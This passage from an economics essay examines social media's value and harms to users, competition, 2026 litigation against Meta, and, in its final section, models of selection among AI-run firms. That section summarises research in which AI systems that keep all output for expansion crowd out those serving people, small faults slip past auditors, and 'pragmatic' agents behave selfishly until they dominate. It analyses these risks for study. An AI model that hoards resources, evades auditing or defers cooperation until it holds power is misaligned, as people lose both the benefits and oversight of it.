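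The prices imply a very large consumer surplus. At $180 each, America's 172 million Facebook users would want about $31 billion to give it up for four weeks, or $400 billion a year. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use similar experiments to value free online services, found that the median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month, which is lower but still a lot for a free service. However, people often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, which may inflate all of these figures.

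People who want more from Facebook than a good mood may ask for a lot of money to leave it, even if leaving improves their mood. Some participants in the 2018 trial said they had felt cut off from people they liked, or had been unable to post for a family birthday. One said they were an introvert and relied on Facebook for company. Also, people who asked for $102 or more did not take part in the trial, and they may benefit most from Facebook.

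People may also expect to miss a platform more than they do. After a month off Facebook, participants lowered the price they wanted for staying off a second month by 13% compared with people who had kept using it. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. But most of the price remained, so this mistake explains only a small part of it.

### Habit and self-control

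People may also use a platform more than they think is sensible. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2021), an experiment on about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to reduce their social media use for three weeks. Use stayed lower for weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that scrolling is partly a habit. Other participants received an app that let them set daily limits. They set limits even though they didn't have to, and their use fell by about 16%.

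The limits are the more telling result, because someone who already scrolls as much as she wants has no reason to restrict her use tomorrow. Using a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still put the share at about a third. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to put off work, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an account from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where some of the researchers work.

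These people would not necessarily be better off without social media. Suppose a woman watches videos in bed. She gets 11 points of pleasure from the first ten minutes, 10 from the next ten, and one point less from each ten minutes after that. She also loses 6 points to tiredness the next day for every ten minutes she watches. If she weighed this properly, she would stop after an hour, when ten more minutes would give her less than 6 points of pleasure. But late at night she gives tomorrow's tiredness only half the weight she should, so she watches for an hour and a half.

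| | Time | Pleasure | Tiredness | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she would choose on reflection | 60 minutes | 51 | 36 | 15 |
| What she does | 90 minutes | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Deleting the app | 0 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A third of her viewing comes from poor self-control, but she would still be worse off deleting the app, so she needs a limit instead. If she doesn't realise that she will watch too much, she will ask for 15 points to give up an app that is really worth 9 to her. She will overestimate its value but still be right that it benefits her. If tiredness took away 8 points instead of 6, she would watch for 80 minutes and end up 4 points worse off, while expecting to gain 6. To tell whether people would be better off leaving, we therefore need to know both how much of their use comes from self-control problems and how much they enjoy the rest.

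### The collective trap

Even someone with perfect self-control may use a platform she wishes did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked them about a plan in which other students at their university would leave too.

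The researchers asked each student three questions. The first was how much money she would need to leave the platform by herself. The second was how much she would need if the researchers had offered all the other participating students money to leave as well. The third was whether she would rather keep things as they were or have everyone's account deactivated, including her own. She could ask for money to accept the deactivation, or give up money to bring it about.

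| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average price to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price to leave when others have had the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to leave by herself but would pay $24 for everyone to leave together. To see how both can be sensible, we can set the value of a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok at zero. U is the value of the month if she and the others all use it, and N is its value if only the others do. She would pay $24 to get from U to zero, so U is −$24. Her price for leaving alone is U − N = $55, so N is −$79. If we treat a campus where most students have left as one where all of them have, her $39 price for leaving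 after the others is the value of a month in which only she uses TikTok.

| | Others use TikTok | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | +$39 |
| She doesn't use it | −$79 | $0 |

A student is better off using TikTok by $55 if the others stay and by $39 if they leave. Since everyone reasons this way, they all use it, and each ends up $24 worse off than if nobody used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Among students who wanted a platform gone, the most common reason for still using it was fear of missing out, cited by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, *Product market traps in social media*, 2026).

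This is a deeper problem for the pro-market view than poor information or weak will. In the plumber example, a willing buyer showed that a repair was worth more to her than it cost, because her life would have gone on as before if she had refused. A student who refuses TikTok still lives on a campus where the others use it, and she can't follow what they are talking about. If she chooses to use it, her choice shows that using it is better for her than being left out, but she may still be worse off than she was before the others used it.

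It also changes what competition rewards. A platform keeps its users as long as U − N is high, and it can raise U − N by lowering N. Suppose TikTok made its videos harder to watch without an account, and N fell from −$79 to −$89. Its users would then want $65 to leave instead of $55, even though they had gained nothing. An investor who saw only the higher amount might think the product had improved. Bursztyn and colleagues give the real example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles and messages from other iPhones in blue. This may sell iPhones by making it embarrassing not to have one.

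### How far to trust the trap

Bursztyn and colleagues asked another group of students the same questions, but about map apps, in case the first group had simply disliked big technology companies or liked the thought of everyone else putting down their phones. On average, the second group wanted money to accept everyone losing their maps, so the questions don't automatically produce a negative valuation.

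The students had to imagine the mass departure. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of it happening at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely were at least as keen as the rest for everyone to leave, which suggests that doubt about the departure did not produce the result.

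The samples were also small and unusual, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, of whom 72% were women. Only about half of the users the researchers approached agreed to take part. Among those who refused the Instagram study, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the average student probably likes Instagram more than these figures suggest. The trap is also fairly weak for Instagram, since the median user would have wanted money to accept everyone leaving the platform.

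The TikTok answers also seem inconsistent, since 60% of users would pay for everyone on campus to leave for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some of them may have wanted a shared break without wanting the platform to disappear permanently. For Instagram, 46% would pay for the four-week break and 57% would prefer a world without the platform. The answers are good evidence that a platform can be worth less to its users than the amount they would demand to leave it, but the exact dollar figures are less certain.

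The trap is also hard to reconcile with the deactivation trials. In the table, a student who quits TikTok while others stay loses $55, but people who quit Facebook or Instagram while others stayed felt slightly better. Perhaps the students exaggerated what they would miss, a possibility Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge. But if that were the whole explanation, people who had just spent a month away should have lowered the price they asked for staying off by much more than 13%. I suspect that people who leave lose contacts and information they care about but that hardly affect their mood from week to week. Being left out of a friend's plans may also hurt more after a year than after a month.

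Trials in which individuals leave a platform on their own can't measure what would happen if everyone left. They miss the harm to people who don't use the platform and the harm that users would escape only by leaving together. They also miss some benefits. If Facebook disappeared, a charity that finds its volunteers there would lose them all at once.

### Teenagers

The deactivation trials recruited adults, although the public argument is mostly about teenagers. The closest evidence in the 2020 trials comes from women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram. That would move a woman from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 54th. The improvement for every other group was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between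 the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Between 2008 and 2022, the mental health of Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations on one measure of distress. The effect of leaving Instagram for five weeks at that age is about 17% as large. This doesn't mean that Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because a five-week break can't measure the effect of growing up with the app over fifteen years, and many other things changed during that time.

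Most research on younger teenagers compares those who use social media a lot with those who use it less. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks social media is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health, objects that such averages combine television with Instagram and boys with girls. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replies that teenagers may turn to social media because they are already unhappy.

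The 2018 trial gives some support to Odgers. Before it began, people who used Facebook more were less happy, but if Facebook had caused all of that difference, leaving would have helped nearly three times as much as it did. In the 2020 trials, comparisons of this kind erred in both directions and sometimes suggested that a platform was helping when the experiment showed that it was harmful. The strength of a correlation among teenagers therefore doesn't show whether social media is safe or dangerous for them.

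Teenagers' own accounts are mixed as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that in Facebook's internal research, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that on 11 other subjects, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both findings rely on the girls knowing what affected their mood, which is difficult for anyone.

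Experiments on children are rare. *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (Schmidt-Persson et al., 2024) reported on 89 Danish families with 181 children. Half the families handed over their phones and tablets for two weeks and cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week per person. Their children's emotional and social difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation, several times the effect in the adult trials. But parents supplied the ratings and knew which group they were in. The families also cut back on games and television, and they did it together, so the benefit might have come from the parents' attention.

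Haidt's argument resembles the collective trap. A girl who leaves Instagram while her classmates stay may feel worse because she is alone, even if the whole class would be happier without it. To test this, researchers need to see a platform reach or leave an entire group. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, uses Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005. It compares students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with that at colleges that didn't yet. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than leaving Facebook improved it in 2020.

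That estimate includes the effect on students who never joined, which a trial of individual users misses. But it covers only college students, at a time when Facebook was much smaller and simpler. Facebook had no news feed then, so the harm can't have come from ranking posts by engagement. Braghieri and colleagues think it came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with their classmates, which they could do by looking through one another's profiles.

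## Whether more competition or new law narrows the gap

Some people stay on a platform that makes them worse off. More competition should help them if they stay only because their contacts are there, as Doctorow thinks, but it could harm them further if they stay because the product is hard to resist.

### Rivalry for scarce time

In *Addictive Platforms* (2023), the economists Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim model the second possibility. Each platform is free, earns money from users' attention and chooses how addictive to make its service. A user decides which platforms to join and then divides her time among them. A more addictive service is worth less to her overall, but once she has joined, each extra minute is more tempting.

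Suppose a user has an hour free each evening. An ordinary app is worth 8 + 8a − a²/2 points to her if she spends 10a minutes on it, and an app with extra pull is worth −8 + 10a − a²/2. The app with extra pull is worth less for any amount of time up to an hour, but each additional minute on it adds more than it would on the ordinary app. She divides her hour among apps to get the most value.

| Apps available | Minutes on each | Value to the user |
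|---|---|---|
| One ordinary app | 60 | 38 |
| Two ordinary apps | 30 and 30 | 55 |
| One with extra pull, one ordinary | 40 and 20 | 46 |
| Two with extra pull | 30 and 30 | 35 |

A single app has no reason to add pull because it already gets the user's whole hour. With two apps, the first to add pull gains ten minutes an evening, and the other can win them back only by adding it too. Each then gets 30 minutes, as before, but the user now gets 35 points, less than she got from one ordinary app. She keeps both because dropping one would leave her with 34.

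Ichihashi and Kim show that competition can harm users in this way when attention is scarce. This is not a general defence of monopoly, because a monopolist would also have a reason to add pull if the user could take more time from her sleep. Ichihashi and Kim also find that restricting use can help. In the example, if each app were limited to 30 minutes, neither would gain from extra pull, and the user could have her 55 points. Letting platforms charge can help too, because a subscriber pays for the value of the whole service rather than for each minute she spends on it.

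*Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) describes an opposing force. When a platform shows too many ads, the users who care most about quality leave first. If they also write the best posts, the platform gets worse for everyone who remains, so its owners have a reason to keep those writers. This protection is weaker when the same creators post the same videos on every app.

### After TikTok arrived

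TikTok's arrival in the United States in 2018 tested both diagnoses. The evidence comes from an antitrust case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which the agency accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta had no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube were competing with it for people's time.

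TikTok avoided the obstacle that Doctorow emphasises. Its main feed shows videos from strangers, selected by predicting what each user will watch, so newcomers could enjoy it without bringing friends. By early 2025, more than 170 million Americans used it each month. Meta copied the format as Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. TikTok later told Australian regulators that its own videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

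By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. The share of Instagram time they spent on Reels had more than tripled in two years. This large change in what people saw happened mostly through one company copying another, without either driving the other out of business.

This case looks more like the phishing diagnosis than Doctorow's. The newcomer won by being harder to stop using, and the established company followed. Facebook's users had told the company in 2018 that posts from people close to them were more meaningful, but strong competition pushed those posts further out of the feed.

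But rivalry was only one cause. Boasberg also found that people had moved their conversations to group chats, many had long lists of friends they no longer knew, and faster phone networks had made video easier to watch. Someone who now shares baby photos with six relatives in a private chat may have lost nothing when Facebook stopped showing them to 400 acquaintances. A study of time on Facebook would not measure the benefit of that chat.

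It is also possible that people simply like short videos. TikTok's growth shows that they choose to watch them, but the American students who would have paid for everyone on campus to leave TikTok also chose to use it. Boasberg had to determine only which companies compete and whether Meta dominated them, not whether users' lives had improved.

He did find that advertisements bother users only slightly. Facebook users who saw none spent 7% more time on the platform, and fewer than one in 10,000 European users paid €5.99 to €7.99 a month for a version without them. The second figure is better evidence because it reflects what people chose to spend. It suggests that a rival offering the same feed with fewer advertisements would not attract many users, which counts against one part of Doctorow's account.

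I think TikTok's entry shows that new competition can succeed without making a platform more useful to its users, but it doesn't show that users ended up worse off. Testing that would require comparing similar people with and without access to short videos, over a period long enough for their friends to change apps too.

### Garages and hospitals

Researchers have measured the effects of competition more directly in markets where the harm is easier to see. In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. A garage that passes a dirty car breaks the law but pleases the car's owner, who may return for repairs worth thousands of dollars over the years. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages. Because the state fixed the price of a test, a garage could not attract drivers by charging less.

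Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. Each additional rival, up to the sixth, had an effect, though a smaller one than the rival before. Garages facing more competition were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, and garages responded less to competition where customers were unlikely to leave. New garages were the most lenient, perhaps because they had few regular customers and could not offer an introductory discount.

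These results could have reflected cleaner cars in areas with more garages, so Bennett and colleagues used a change in the test to check. For cars built before 1996, mechanics measured the exhaust, which they could fake by testing a cleaner car instead. From 2004, mechanics tested newer cars by reading the onboard computer. Competition raised leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain by differences in the cars' condition.

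Credit rating agencies fit the same pattern. As Bennett and colleagues note, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market. This finding supports Akerlof's view that agencies were competing to please the sellers of securities.

English hospitals are a counterexample. From 2006, patients could choose where to have planned treatment, and the government paid hospitals a fixed price for each procedure. Zack Cooper and colleagues, in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), found that death rates from heart attacks then fell faster where patients had more choice. Where competition was one standard deviation higher, the rate fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper reached a similar conclusion in *Death by Market Power* (2013), and found no increase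 in costs.

Critics pointed out that nobody compares hospitals during a heart attack. Both teams used heart attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital was run, assuming that managers who improve planned surgery tend to improve other departments too. The assumption is plausible, but relying on it makes the evidence less direct than the garage records.

An earlier reform in England had the opposite result. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts and could negotiate prices. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that this competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths from heart attacks. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but nobody published death rates, so a hospital could cut the quality of its care without losing contracts.

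| Market | What won customers | Who bore the harm | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York garages | Passing the test | People breathing the air | More lenient tests |
| Credit ratings | A high rating | Investors | Inflated ratings |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Low prices, short waits | Patients, who could not see it | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Quality of care | Patients, who could go elsewhere | Fewer deaths |

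Garages and hospitals both competed at fixed prices, so fixing the price does not determine whether competition helps. That depends on whether the quality that attracts customers is good for people, and whether the people harmed can see the harm and leave. Social media is a mixed case. Users bear much of the harm themselves, as patients do, but they may not notice it for years, and some of it falls on people who never joined.

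In *Competition and moral behavior*, Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) tested whether competition makes individuals behave less morally. They invited research teams to design experiments, chose 45 of the 95 designs at random, and ran them online with 18,123 participants. They found a small average effect, with competition making behaviour less moral by slightly under 0.1 standard deviations.

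The true effect varied considerably between designs, so running only one of them could have led to a misleading conclusion. We would expect this variation if the type of competition matters more than the amount. The experiments also could not capture selection, because nobody lost a business for behaving well. Pressure may make a garage owner only slightly less honest, but if honest garages close, the garages drivers use will still become much less honest on average.

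### Making harm expensive

A law can change what competition rewards without weakening competition, for example by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June. Both companies had said they would appeal, and Meta argued that no one could link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

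Her lawyers argued that the products' design had harmed her, and made no claim about individual posts. This mattered because Section 230, a provision of a 1996 American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first to treat social media apps as defective products. A verdict about one woman is weak evidence about the average user, but it shows companies what a harmed user might cost them.

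The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. On 18 August a federal trial began in Oakland, California, in which four states, the first of 29, accused Meta of designing its apps to keep children hooked. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified, but Zuckerberg did not have to. On 26 August Meta settled with 51 attorneys general for up to about $17 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing.

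Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The table shows how long Meta took to earn each amount at that rate.

| Case | Meta's cost | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico child safety verdict | $375 million | 16 hours |
| Settlement with the states, guaranteed part | $12 billion | 22 days |
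| Settlement with the states, in full | $17.1 billion | 31 days |

Spread over ten years, the full settlement costs less than 1% of that revenue each year, which is why Fortune (2026) called it a 1% tax. Revenue from American minors may be a better comparison, since most of the total comes from adults and from other countries. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Instagram had earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in the previous year. The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about a quarter of that amount.

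Even a large payment does little to change a company's behavior if the company owes it regardless of what it does next. Managers have more reason to change a design if they expect future harm to cost the company money. Suppose a feature brings in an extra $100 million a year and seriously harms 1,000 teenagers. If one in a hundred of them wins $6 million, the feature costs the company $60 million, and it still profits from keeping the feature. If one in fifty wins, the cost is $120 million, and the company loses money by keeping it. The number of successful claims therefore matters as much as the size of each award.

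Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg estimate of about 9,800 pending injury cases against the four largest social media companies. At the average of the two reported settlements, $3.5 million, these cases would cost about $34 billion in total. That is only a rough guide, because about 2,000 of the plaintiffs are school districts and some claims will fail. One teenager whose case was due for trial in August dropped the remaining claims against Meta without a settlement, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

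Penalties can also be much larger. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about 45 days' revenue, though that case concerned users' privacy and hate speech (Geo News, *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

### Rules that bind one company

The settlement also requires Meta to change its products. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes. An independent auditor will check its compliance.

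Other changes depend on teenagers choosing them. They can ask for a feed that does not use their personal data to select posts, and they can turn off autoplay, but few may do so. *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that at the trial, the states produced an internal document showing that only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature. The settlement does not change infinite scroll, and Jennifer King of Stanford criticises this omission in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

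A limit on one company's apps may mostly send teenagers to another's. The paediatrician Dimitri Christakis and colleagues estimated the effect from the phone records of 1,803 young Android users between 2020 and 2025. Segye Ilbo's *청소년 SNS 이용 제한, 5개 플랫폼으로 확대해야*, a Korean newspaper report on the study, gives the main figures:

| Rule | Affected if it covers only Meta's apps | Affected if it also covers TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube |
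|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 64.4% | 86.2% |

The daily limit barely affects most teenagers because Meta's apps took up only about a fifth of their social media time. For the 92% who stay under it, making the apps more engaging would still bring Meta more minutes. The night block affects many more teenagers, though they could open TikTok instead. Christakis and his co-author Lauren Hale have served as expert witnesses in lawsuits over social media, according to Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?*, but the phone records don't depend on their opinions. The records omit iPhones and may miss use on other devices.

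Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) also says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another." The company therefore made about $5 billion of the payment conditional on its rivals accepting similar rules and paying comparable sums. If they do, Meta will also cut its daily limit to one hour and block teenagers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

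As with the fish farms' filters, a rule works best if it binds every competitor. A one-hour limit on each app would also reduce the reward for making an app more addictive, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model. Meta has agreed to pay more if its rivals face the same rules, which suggests that it expects to lose young users to those rivals if they don't.

In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying officials a "bounty" to impose rules on its competitors. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's product promises fairly weak compared with Meta's. States that want the extra money may be tempted to accept weak terms, and if those terms do not count as equivalent to Meta's, Meta's stricter limits will never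 take effect.

### Keeping under-16s off

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required all the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that don't. In principle, this could free teenagers from the collective trap, because a whole school class would leave Instagram together.

By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian government. Australia has around 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had several accounts. The figure shows that companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age, or whether those who left felt better. Children who left may be worse off than before if half their class stayed.

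An earlier law in South Korea suggests that partial limits may do little. From 2011 to 2021, the country barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as Meta's night block. Jiyun Choi and colleagues found in 2018 that the policy had almost no practical effect on how much teenagers used the internet. Children could borrow a parent's identity or find something else to do online.

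A law that bans children from a platform also removes the company's commercial reason to build a safer version for them. A 14-year-old who gets in by claiming to be 19 will then see the adult version. Heavy fines can make up for this only if regulators can tell when a company has let her in.

### Speech, privacy and small services

Some critics of the verdicts doubt that anyone can separate a platform's design from its content. Autoplay keeps people watching only if the videos are compelling, so a company that fears lawsuits over autoplay may remove compelling videos, including good ones. Choosing which posts to show is also an editorial decision, which the First Amendment may protect. This objection is strong against holding companies liable for recommending particular subjects, but weaker against a rule that silences notifications at 2 a.m., because that rule applies whatever the message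 is about.

Keller adds that the First Amendment bars many of the laws states have tried to pass, and that private settlements offer a way around it. Legislators debate a law in public and people affected by it can challenge it in court, but neither teenagers nor adults had a comparable chance to object to Meta's settlement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that the terms seem to let attorneys general enforce Meta's rules about content. EFF (2026) also objects that Meta will have to estimate the age of every user, including adults. Greene (2026), in *EFF Statement on Meta Settlement*, warns that Meta will have to collect more personal information to do this, which thieves could steal and governments could demand.

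Liability may also favour the largest companies. A forum that earns $2 a year from each of its 100,000 users has annual revenue of $200,000. A $6 million judgment would equal 30 years of its revenue, whereas Meta earned its share of the Los Angeles award in 11 minutes. Even a lawsuit that the forum won could ruin it, and age checks cost money to set up however few people use them. Rules meant to restrain Meta could therefore protect it from the small rivals that Doctorow hopes will discipline it. Legislators could reduce this risk by exempting small services or setting penalties as a share of revenue, though some small services are dangerous to children too.

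One proposal is to get platforms to compete on safety, which would need neither age checks nor large damages. Haidt and Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher, disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, but they are building a regular survey of what teenagers experience on each platform. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* compares the survey to the crash ratings that led carmakers to compete on safety. Parents could see which app exposes children to the most unwanted contact or bullying, and choose accordingly.

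The English hospitals give some support to this idea, since competition there improved care only after patients had more information and prices were fixed. But a parent who knows that an app is unsafe may still allow it if all her daughter's friends use it. Ratings also work only when customers want what the ratings measure. If New York published a ranking of garages by how often they passed cars, many drivers would use it to find the most lenient one.

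## Whether service to humans survives selection among AI-run organisations

A driver who wants a lenient mechanic can go to one who is already lenient, without changing any mechanic's mind. Companies can choose AI systems in the same way, so a market can change how AI behaves even if no system learns anything after release.

Suppose a parcel company tests two programs that plan delivery routes. One keeps vans away from schools at closing time, while the other ignores schools and delivers 3% more parcels. The company keeps the second program, its rivals buy the same one, and the developer builds next year's version from whichever sold better. Within a few years most vans drive past schools at closing time, although neither program changed. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count each cycle of training and release as one generation of AI, which they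 put at three months to a year. That allows 25 to 120 generations of AI for each human one. A rule that stopped systems from learning after release would make them easier to test, but it would not affect this kind of selection.

Several economists have modelled what might happen if AI made most of the decisions in an economy and AI systems competed for the resources to expand. These economists usually call an AI "aligned" if it gives up some growth to benefit people, whether or not an owner has told it to.

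### How quickly sharing can disappear

Suppose 99% of AI-run companies ("sharers") send half of their output to people and reinvest the rest, while the other 1% ("keepers") reinvest everything. In each round, new companies replace all the old ones, and a company that invested twice as much founds twice as many successors. The ratio of keepers to sharers therefore doubles each round, starting from 1:99. After six rounds it is 64:99, so keepers make up 39% of the population, and after seven they make up 56%.

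This is the replicator equation in steps instead of continuous time. If sharers give away a fraction s of their output, the number of rounds until keepers reach half is:

rounds = ln 99 / −ln(1 − s)

The formula assumes that the whole population turns over each round. The second row of the table relaxes this.

| Share sent to people | Companies replaced each round | Rounds until keepers reach half |
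|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 7 |
| 50% | 40% | 15 |
| 5% | 100% | 90 |

If each generation lasts three months to a year, 90 generations would take 22 to 90 years. A small sacrifice therefore only delays the outcome.

All of this assumes that sharing earns nothing in return. A company that gives away half its output would keep pace if doing so doubled that output, for example by attracting customers. The formal models differ mainly in who might reward sharing or punish companies that keep everything.

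### When buyers can't see inside

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people are in a strong position, since they own every firm and decide how much electricity each machine gets. The software in each machine divides the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines that carry the same software. The best machine for people makes exactly one replacement for itself and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. A copying error then creates a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement.

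If buyers can read the software, the price of the faulty machine's copies can fall to zero. Its owner would then lose money by running it at full power, so the owner gives it too little electricity to multiply. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty machine's copies sell for the same price as the others, so it gets the same power and spreads.

Ely and Szentes' main result covers the cases in between, where buyers get a reading of how many new machines each machine makes. Suppose a reading can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily less likely until the likelihood reaches zero at 0.1. A good machine's reading never exceeds 1.1, so buyers scrap all the copies of any machine whose reading does.

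| New machines made | Chance of detection | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | × 1.00095 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | × 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | × 0.92 |

Buyers stop large faults from spreading, but not small ones. Halving the excess halves the machine's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so however precise the readings are, some fault is small enough to spread. The only stable outcome is an economy where machines make only machines. People get nothing, and the machines multiply until each has just enough electricity to replace itself.

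The result depends on buyers accepting any reading that a good machine could have given, but real buyers can pool their evidence. If errors average out, the mean of 10,000 readings from machines with the same software would easily reveal an excess of 0.01, even though a single reading rarely would. This should work for a standard AI model that thousands of companies use under one name, but less well for agents that each company has modified. The result also depends on large errors being rarer than small ones. If they were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 machine 5% of the time, which is enough to make it shrink.

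Ely and Szentes also assume that nobody can repair the software, and they compare the economy's possible resting points without estimating how long moving between them would take. Their theorem is a strong reason not to rely on prices alone, but it doesn't show that a market with good auditors would fail.

### When AI agents police one another

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, models AI farmers that operate without any human control. Each grows either barley or hops, so they have to trade with each other to make beer. Each farmer divides its beer between people and the expansion of its farm. When a farm dies, the farmers who invested most in expansion are the most likely to acquire its replacement. Every farmer follows a written constitution, a short list of principles that a potential partner can read before agreeing to trade.

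Farmers who share with everyone die out, as in the reinvestment example. They last longer if they also refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share, because a selfish farmer surrounded by farmers with this rule can't make beer. But while everyone shares, a farmer loses nothing by dropping the rule. Farmers without it can therefore accumulate, and selfish newcomers can then trade with them. A second rule, against trading with farmers who tolerate selfish partners, has the same problem, because farmers lose nothing by dropping that one either.

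Chassang closes the gap with a self-referential rule: refuse any partner who lacks the same rule. If these strict enforcers share half their beer, they drive out selfish invaders who make up less than a third of the population. But strict enforcers do badly in a selfish population, because they refuse most trades and still give away half of what they make. They can take over only once they exceed two-thirds of the population.

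That difference matters when constitutions keep changing by accident. If there are ten farmers, and errors are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population would consist of strict enforcers only about 0.2% of the time. This share is smaller in larger populations.

The most durable farmers in the model are pragmatic. They behave selfishly, and people get nothing from them, until they have a large majority. Then they start sharing and excluding others. When the population has only pragmatic and selfish farmers and errors are very rare, the pragmatic ones make up the whole population at least half the time.

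Chassang also ran simulations in which an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, made the farmers' decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in every round. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, and the table gives averages over ten runs.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Units of beer sent to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
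| Share at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners without strict trading rules | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Adjust sharing and strictness to what others do | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

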